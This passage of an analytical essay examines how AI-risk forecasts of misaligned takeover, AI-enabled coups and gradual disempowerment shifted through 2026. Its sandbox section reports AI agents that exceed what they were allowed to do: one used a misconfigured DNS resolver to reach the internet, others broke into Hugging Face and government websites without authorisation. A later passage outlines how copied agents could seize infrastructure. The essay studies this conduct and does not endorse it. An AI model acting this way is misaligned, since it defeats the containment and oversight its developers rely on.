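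The French pattern fits any of three explanations. Companies may have started by not hiring beginners, whose tasks are easiest to automate, and may replace experienced workers later. Or they may have hired too many people before 2023, or be waiting to see what AI can do.

All of this is still far from a loss of political influence. Employees still receive about half of national income, so employers need them and governments depend heavily on taxing what they earn and spend. Workers supplied only 5% of revenue in the earlier example of a state that could ignore them. Politicians also still respond to the public. Axios reported in September that Americans were turning against AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Jedlička expected such resistance to begin before AI had done much economic damage.

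In Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages rise before they collapse, so good news about jobs in 2026 is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. It also means that bad news from a few entry-level occupations can't be strong evidence for it. Nobody appears to have cited these labour statistics as a reason to change their estimate of the probability of permanent disempowerment.

### AI agents that escaped from their sandboxes

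Developers test AI models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model off the internet and out of other people's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that they hadn't technically escaped, because someone had accidentally left them connected to the internet.

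OpenAI rebuilt its defences, but they failed again on 20 September. A research model still in training found a misconfigured DNS resolver, a server that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring detected this. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that this was the company's second pause in about a month. OpenAI had also disclosed other cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, such as by entering government websites without authorisation.

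The incidents show that AI systems sometimes do what their makers have forbidden and that a leading company couldn't reliably contain them, but not that any model wanted lasting control over people. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the delayed Astra model had become more persistent in completing its tasks. A persistent agent may treat a security barrier as another obstacle, like a missing file or a broken program, and have no plans beyond finishing the job.

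That explanation is only partly reassuring, because a much more capable agent with the same habit might treat its human supervisors as an obstacle too. Christiano has a similar worry about training. Developers reward agents for high scores, and he writes that this could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks if doing so brings more reward. He long considered this a theoretical possibility and thinks the recent incidents show it is more than that.

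Monitoring did catch the September escape, and the company stopped commercially valuable work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in its containment. But it admits that it can't guarantee containment will hold against more capable AI.

Researchers cited these events as a reason to worry more. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the incidents, combined with apparently faster progress in AI, had convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief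 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among those who hoped the industry would slow down. No comparable group said that Mythos or the Pentagon dispute had changed its mind about coups.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In February Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". It changed the rating to "low" in August, but said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

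Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from the remaining kinds of misalignment.

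In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

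The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating will last. If there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 30% chance that it would do so if it were capable, the risk is 0.3%. If a later model is no better aligned but has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 15%. A low rating based on good alignment would survive such an increase in capability, unlike one based on the model's weakness.

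METR's opinion also concerned models that existed by 15 July, and capabilities have grown since. In its second review, in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR saw extensive private data for this review, while the October review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, though METR says Anthropic changed none of the conclusions.

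More automation inside AI companies could also make coups easier, because fewer people would be left to notice a secret loyalty. An early warning about automated research is therefore also a warning about human takeover, though Anthropic doesn't present it that way. The essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the report's three threat models as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, with no separate one for human takeover. Anthropic's eighth claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, would presumably cover a secret loyalty, but only as part of the argument about misaligned AI.

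### The argument over extinction in September

In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views and became bigger news when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

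Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk a "not unreasonable estimate". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has said that any figure is a wild guess and that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. None of this was new evidence about AI. Axios pointed out that influential people in the field had given similar numbers for years, and Hubinger didn't say that his own estimate had gone up.

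Some readers suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, since it was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That would be an odd way to attract investors, and Hubinger's admission that there was no plan was unflattering to his employer. But we can't judge whether the 10% estimate is right from his motives.

The argument did affect which dangers people discussed. Axios described two broad ways AI might kill everyone: people could turn it into a weapon or lose control of it. It mentioned centralised power as something a rogue AI might bring about. It hardly mentioned a dictator with obedient AI, the main subject of the coup report. Newspapers had never paid much attention to that scenario, though, so the public debate stayed on misaligned AI rather than returning to it.

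Questions about extinction also give more weight to misaligned takeover than to power concentration or gradual disempowerment. A human dictator needs people to rule, or at least has no strong reason to kill them all, and a slow loss of human influence might not threaten anyone's life for generations. A forecaster as worried about dictators as Davidson is could still attribute most of her probability of extinction by 2036 to misaligned AI.

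### What changed in Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. He has published estimates of the risk of misaligned takeover at several dates, which makes them the most useful for testing whether opinions moved back towards that risk.

| Date | What he estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover, with no deadline | 22% |
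| September 2026 | Loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within three years | 15% |
| Early November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Mid-November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The 50% comes from the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He told the audience there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, as both Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported. In the takeover he described, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. Even if people survived, he said, they would no longer govern themselves.

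The coin flip wasn't his overall estimate, because he hoped governments would slow AI down. He gave the last number in the table to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, and said the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

His answer of "more like 10% than 1%" is too rough to show that his estimate for the next year rose from 4% to 10% in about two months. In proportional terms, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so his September figure of 4% is also closer to 10%. He probably had become more worried, since the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month impressed him, but it is hard to say how much more.

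Christiano's September numbers also don't necessarily mean that he thought a takeover was more likely in the long run than he did in 2023. Someone could expect a 22% chance of takeover over the whole future and believe that 15 of those percentage points fall in the next three years. His expected timing clearly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, similarly wrote that, except for the timing, Christiano's picture was remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016.

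Christiano told Patel that if nobody slowed down, there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a significantly more than 10% chance of takeover. If only a superintelligent AI could take over, these estimates imply that the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists is above 30% (10 in 33). That figure is so high partly because he thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

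*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises an interview about how Christiano thinks AI could take over. A group of AI agents inside a company first gains effective control over it. This would resemble the way OpenAI's agents briefly broke into Hugging Face, but on a far larger scale. The agents then copy themselves elsewhere, and billions of copies take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet. They could then overthrow the US government. Häggström found the interview so persuasive that it added to his recent shift towards expecting drastic change within months.

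Christiano speaks as a private citizen, but his position at OpenAI might still affect what he says. One commenter on his September statement thought being a director had softened his tone, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. If he did soften what he said, his real estimates would be higher than the published ones.

He didn't publish a new estimate for the dangers other than takeover, so nobody can tell whether their share of his total has fallen since 2023, when it was slightly more than half.

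### Whether concern moved back towards misaligned takeover

The events of late 2026 made several prominent researchers more worried that people would soon lose control of AI. They cited the escapes and the pace of progress, so they were responding to evidence and not only changing definitions. The earlier shift therefore partly reversed, at least in what the field discussed most urgently.

The effect on risk shares is harder to judge, because faster progress could bring both kinds of takeover closer. Suppose a forecaster began the year with a 10% chance of takeover by misaligned AI and a 10% chance of takeover by humans. This means she put the chance of human takeover at about 11% (10 in 90) if misaligned AI doesn't take over first. After the year's events, she doubles her estimate for misaligned takeover to 20%.

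| | Misaligned takeover | Human takeover | Human share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| She doubles only misaligned takeover | 20% | 8.9% | 31% |
| She also doubles the chance that people seize power if AI does not | 20% | 17.8% | 47% |

The year's events reverse much of the shift in the second row but barely affect it in the third, even though she is far more worried about both risks there. The third row would suit someone who thinks rapid automation would leave courts and parliaments no time to adopt the safeguards against coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend.

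Gradual disempowerment is less of a concern for people who expect superintelligence soon. A process that takes decades can't do much damage if superintelligence arrives next year, and even Critch placed most of his slow scenario between 2030 and 2040. People who expect AI to improve more slowly have less reason to turn their attention from gradual disempowerment to other risks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. That would leave fourteen years for wages, taxes and political bargaining power to change, which is long enough for much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

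## 2023 to 2026: did the definition of catastrophe widen?

The events of 2026 gave forecasters new evidence about misaligned takeover. But a cause's share of the total risk can also change without new evidence about that cause. Another cause may become less likely, or a forecaster may count outcomes she used to leave out or move an outcome from one category to another. Counting more outcomes or recategorizing them doesn't change what she expects to happen.

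### When expectations change

Suppose a forecaster gives misaligned AI a 40% chance of taking over, and thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that people will. Her overall chance of human takeover is 6% (60% × 10%), which is 13% of the two risks combined. Then alignment research goes well, and she cuts her estimate of AI takeover to 10%. Human takeover rises only to 9% (90% × 10%), but its share of the combined risk jumps to 47%. That share grew even though she trusts leaders as much as before and her estimate of the combined risk fell from 46% to 19%. Davidson became more interested in coups partly because he grew more optimistic about alignment in this way.

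New evidence about people would have a weaker effect on human takeover's share of total takeover risk. Suppose she keeps AI takeover at 40%, but doubles her estimate of human takeover, conditional on no AI takeover, from 10% to 20% after a president tries to buy an army of personally loyal robots. The overall probability of human takeover then rises from 6% to 12%, and its share from 13% to 23%. To reach a 47% share through such evidence alone, she would have to raise the conditional estimate to 60%. A forecaster can therefore assign human takeover a much larger share without learning anything alarming about the people who might attempt it.

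Her total helps distinguish these cases because it falls with good news about alignment and rises with bad news about people. But it also rises when she counts more outcomes as catastrophes.

### When only the counting changes

In Christiano's 2023 estimates, diagrammed in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a broader definition of catastrophe raises the total risk but lowers the share from AI takeover. He puts the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with AI takeover accounting for 11 of those 20 percentage points, or 55%. He puts the probability of an irreversibly damaged future at 46%, with AI takeover accounting for 22 points, or 48%.

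The total more than doubles, but AI takeover's share falls by only seven points because the wider definition adds 11 points for takeovers that most people survive and 15 points for other irreversible mistakes. If someone added the other mistakes but still counted only the takeovers that killed most people, AI takeover's share would fall much further, to 11 of 35 points, or 31%. This inconsistency is easy to introduce because people often discuss AI takeover in terms of extinction and dictatorship in terms of lost freedom.

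One reader of Christiano's figures, who put the chance of a ruined future at 80% to 90%, had assumed that Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing that it was 46%, the reader concluded that their estimates were closer than they had seemed.

Counting outcomes other than extinction raises some forecasters' estimates far more than others'. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12% and his chance of extinction by 2050 at least 9%. Extinction therefore made up at least three-quarters of what he called doom. A listener who objected to this ratio put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%, which is only a sixth of the total. Part of the difference between each person's two figures comes from timing, because their estimates of doom had no deadline.

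Widening the definition of catastrophe can even increase AI's share of the total. A LessWrong commenter expected a 90% chance of disempowerment and a 30% chance of extinction if AGI arrived within a few years. If the 90% includes the extinctions, the other 60 percentage points are futures in which people survive but AI systems presumably hold the power. Someone who added those futures to an extinction-only definition would focus more on AI.

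Other forecasters define doom by its cause. One uses "p(doom)" for the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and puts it at 2.6%. That forecaster gives about 8% to extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI in the near future, so their p(doom) covers only about a quarter of the combined 10.6%.

Relabelling a scenario changes how risk is divided among categories but not the total. In the 2020 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the three scenarios about misaligned AI received about 50% of the risk, including 18% for the slow "whimper" from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. If a later reader classifies the whimper as gradual disempowerment, the misalignment share drops to about 32% without any change in respondents' answers. The survey's definition of the whimper excluded cases in which a hostile superintelligence or influence-seeking AIs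 also took over, so the full 18% can be reclassified. Individual answers for a typical scenario differed from the average by 9 to 18 points, so the shift from relabelling is about as large as the difference between one researcher's answer and another's.

Other writers relabel in the opposite direction. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion by what people expect from superintelligence. Its "extinction doctrine" is the view that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, including by organisations gradually handing their decisions to AI. Critch gave 35% to extinction after losing control of an early AGI and 50% to extinction through a gradual handover. Under this scheme, loss of control accounts for all 85 percentage points. If gradual handover is counted separately, loss of control accounts for only 35 of them (41%).

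Amadori and colleagues put coups under the "dominance doctrine", the view that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain overwhelming military superiority. In a "snap coup", for example, an engineer might hide a back door in the winning country's AI and use it to take over the state. Their "replacement doctrine" is the view that AI will do much of people's work without causing a catastrophe. Some who hold this view expect AI to replace nearly all workers, who will remain in the economy as consumers and owners of capital. That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, which they consider an enormous loss. Two researchers could therefore forecast the same prosperous, automated economy and disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

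People can also change what an estimate refers to when they cite it. Amadori and colleagues list Christiano's estimate as 50% in a collection of probabilities that humans will go extinct from losing control of superintelligence. In 2023, Christiano gave an 11% probability to an AI takeover that kills most people. The 50% is much closer to the 46% he gave for a ruined future from any cause. He had published his detailed figures largely because people misread some numbers he gave on a podcast.

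A forecaster may change her estimates and her categories at the same time. Suppose she starts with a 40% chance of AI takeover and a 6% chance of human takeover, so AI takeover makes up 87% of her total. Over several years, she lowers her estimate of AI takeover to 20%. She also raises the chance of human takeover, given no AI takeover, from 10% to 15%, which makes its overall chance 12%. If she also starts counting gradual disempowerment, which she has always thought 10% likely, her total becomes 42%, and AI takeover makes up 48% of it.

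We can't say exactly how much of that fall came from her new evidence about people, because the answer depends on the order in which she makes the changes. The evidence accounts for about nine points if she changes her other estimates before she starts counting gradual disempowerment, and five if she counts it from the beginning and considers the evidence last. To see what she changed her mind about, readers need her separate probabilities from before and after.

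### Whether comfortable survivors have suffered a catastrophe

Futures in which people live well but no longer decide anything important may account for a large part of the total. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, presents this as a likely outcome if AI development continues on its current course. AI systems that cared even slightly about people might keep them comfortable because doing so would take very few resources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a future would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own goals.

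Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that people could be prosperous and permanently disempowered. They count permanent disempowerment as one of three existential outcomes, along with extinction and an irreversible collapse of civilisation. But they set a demanding test for it, which requires humanity to have lost both its influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of getting it back. A country that lets AI run its power grid and courts doesn't meet the test if voters can still replace the systems or change their goals.

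They also show how an estimate can leave out gradual disempowerment by accident. The total probability of an existential outcome has two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(outcome with a worldwide disaster) + P(outcome without one)

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a civilisation-scale disaster, and humanity would then have an 80% chance of avoiding any permanent outcome. The chance of a permanent outcome through disaster is 2% (10% × 20%). If there is also a 3% chance that people permanently lose their influence without a disaster, the total is 5%. A forecaster who reports 2% as the total has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a permanent outcome without a disaster has zero probability. When she later adds the 3%, she is correcting that omission and can keep the same definition.

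Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own. They concede that calling disempowerment existential requires a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. They also point out that multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the three outcomes doesn't generally give the chance of avoiding them all, because the outcomes may not be independent. For example, people who had lost all influence might be more likely to die out.

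Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. Power over others can be legitimate, as when basketball players agree to a coach's authority and benefit from it. Bales calls it domination when it is illegitimate. People are incapacitated if they lose the power to build a good life, and humanity is disenfranchised if it can no longer influence how civilisation develops. Comfortable survivors might have homes, friends and interesting projects, so they would not be incapacitated, but they would be disenfranchised.

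This distinction also shows why AI's growing abilities don't automatically disempower anyone. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more influential, and her patients can do more too. Similarly, AI could gain enormous power to do things while people keep, or even increase, their own power. A forecaster who looked only at humanity's falling share of the economy might overestimate what people had lost.

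In Bales' hardest case, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care somewhat about people, or because people's weapons make an attack too risky. Humans would have no say over nearly all of the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the choice of word depends partly on how bad the outcome is. The loss might be small if the AI civilisation were morally good, but it would be much larger if morality requires people to devote as many resources as possible to good ends and the AI systems wasted them. He adds that the arrangement might be fair once the AI systems existed and had moral status, but that this wouldn't make it wise to create them.

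In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov (2025) thinks a good future would give people the resources and freedom to become far more capable than they are now, with no permanent limit on how much they matter. A comfortable world where AI allowed them only "purely ornamental roles" would fail that standard. But he recognises that many people already feel they have little influence and are content anyway, so they may not see such a world as a disaster. He recommends discussing extinction separately from disempowerment, because an argument about a category that includes both won't move someone who considers disempowerment acceptable.

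Estimates of catastrophe are more useful when they give a separate figure for outcomes in which people survive comfortably. The case for counting these outcomes as catastrophes rests on what humanity might otherwise have achieved, and measuring the survivors' health or income can't settle how much that loss matters. With a separate figure, readers who disagree about its importance can still use the rest of the estimate.

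### Whether a dictatorship would last

A human takeover is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because even a terrible regime may end. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) did not count a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as existential. Past dictators grew old, lost wars or faced revolts. A ruler with AI might avoid all three, especially if technology also stopped him from ageing.

One commenter on the diagrams of Christiano's estimates argued that even giving all political power to one immortal person might not cause irreversible damage, because the future would then depend on that person's psychology, which nobody can predict. The commenter imagined a "Cyber-Caligula" who tyrannised everyone for a thousand years and then perhaps changed his mind. Such a future is far from good, but it doesn't fit Christiano's category of irreversible mistakes either.

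The disagreement depends on whether the ruler's chance of giving up power falls towards zero, as it must for his regime to be permanent. Suppose he has a steady 5% chance of giving up power in any century. The chance that he has done so is about 40% after a thousand years and more than 99% after ten thousand. Over millions of years, a ruler with any steady chance of changing his mind will almost certainly do so.

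The chance that the ruler relents might fall quickly if he ordered his AI systems to preserve his plans even if he later regretted them. Flattering advisers could also keep him from ever having doubts. Before any change of heart, he might use up resources or kill people, which he could not undo. Misaligned AI seems less likely to relent, at least to the researchers whom Amadori and colleagues group under the extinction doctrine, who generally think that nobody will be able to change a superintelligence's goals once it has escaped control.

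The commenter thought an AI-supported oligarchy was far more likely than rule by one person, and less likely to go to extremes. But if its members had to agree on any major change, the system might last long after some of them had come to dislike it.

Sienicki and Sienicki would not accept how long a regime had lasted as proof that it was permanent. They ask for evidence that people will have no realistic way to recover, which is hard to supply for a regime that doesn't exist yet. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate what fraction of dictatorships would last.

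The meaning of disempowerment also depends on whose influence counts. Under Bales's definition, humanity avoids disenfranchisement as long as humans play a central role in shaping civilisation, even if that means the whims of a single dictator who dominates nearly everyone else. It is therefore unclear whether the Summit survey's phrase "permanent human disempowerment" covers a human dictator. Bales also points out that losing control matters more when a democracy loses it than when a cruel dictator does.

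These decisions can change risk shares a great deal. Suppose the forecaster who gives AI takeover 10% and human takeover 9% also thinks that half of AI takeovers would leave people living comfortably, and that half of human takeovers would eventually end with humanity's prospects intact. The table shows human takeover's share of her total.

| | She counts every human takeover | She counts only permanent ones |
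|---|---|---|
| She counts every AI takeover | 47% | 31% |
| She leaves out AI takeovers with comfortable survivors | 64% | 47% |

Her answer ranges from 31% to 64% across the cells, although she expects the same events in each one. The share stays at 47% if she is equally strict about both kinds of takeover, and changes most when she applies a strict standard to one kind and a generous standard to the other.

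### The older definitions already included tyranny

Philosophers who study existential risk can reply that the definition did not need to widen after 2023. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also described an AI-enabled human takeover, more than twenty years before the coup report, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a repressive world government. If the superintelligence became powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers.

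Bostrom called such an ending a "shriek", meaning that an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. He also included takeover by a misaligned superintelligence pursuing faulty goals in this group, and thought these scenarios had substantial probability. His "whimpers" were slower, and included the erosion of human values that Kulveit and colleagues cite as an early version of their idea. He thought it would be misguided to put the risk of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, but he didn't divide that figure among the scenarios.

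Later definitions were no broader. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition alongside his 2012 revision, which replaced "curtail" with the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. Destroying something is worse than curtailing it, so on a literal reading the definition became slightly narrower. Ord explicitly included permanent dystopia too.

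The reply is convincing for a permanent dictatorship, but less so for comfortable disempowerment. Ord meant a future "with little or no value". A future in which billions of people live long, pleasant lives hardly fits that description, even if AI makes all the important decisions. To count it as an existential catastrophe, a forecaster has to rely on the more general idea of lost potential and argue that those people could have achieved something vastly better.

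Many writers accepted the broad definition and then studied only part of it. The EA Forum essay *Not all extinctions are equal* acknowledges that stable totalitarianism may be an existential catastrophe, but covers only catastrophes that end in extinction. That limit is reasonable for one essay, but if most researchers adopt it, readers may come to think that the term covers only extinction. The 2020 survey likewise covered existential catastrophe in general but had no separate category for dictatorship.

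People who consistently used Bostrom and Ord's formal concept of catastrophe paid attention to a wider range of outcomes after 2023, but their definition stayed the same. Many others who quoted a p(doom) meant extinction. If they now include lasting tyranny, they are estimating something different, even if Bostrom and Ord would have included tyranny all along.

Wider attention can also change a forecaster's expectations for good reasons. Someone who had never considered how a robot army might let a president seize power without his generals' support may read the coup report and realise that her old estimate was too low. The argument can justify a higher probability even though nothing in the world has changed. She should also read the objections before deciding how far to raise her estimate, since a scenario can seem more likely simply because someone has described it well.

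Bostrom warned about a similar effect in 2002. He suspected that films and novels lead people to overestimate dangers that make good stories, and suggested they might correct for this by giving more credence to boring ones. That advice supports taking gradual disempowerment more seriously, since much of it would happen through companies buying software, but it adds little to the case for worrying about AI-enabled coups, which would make good films.
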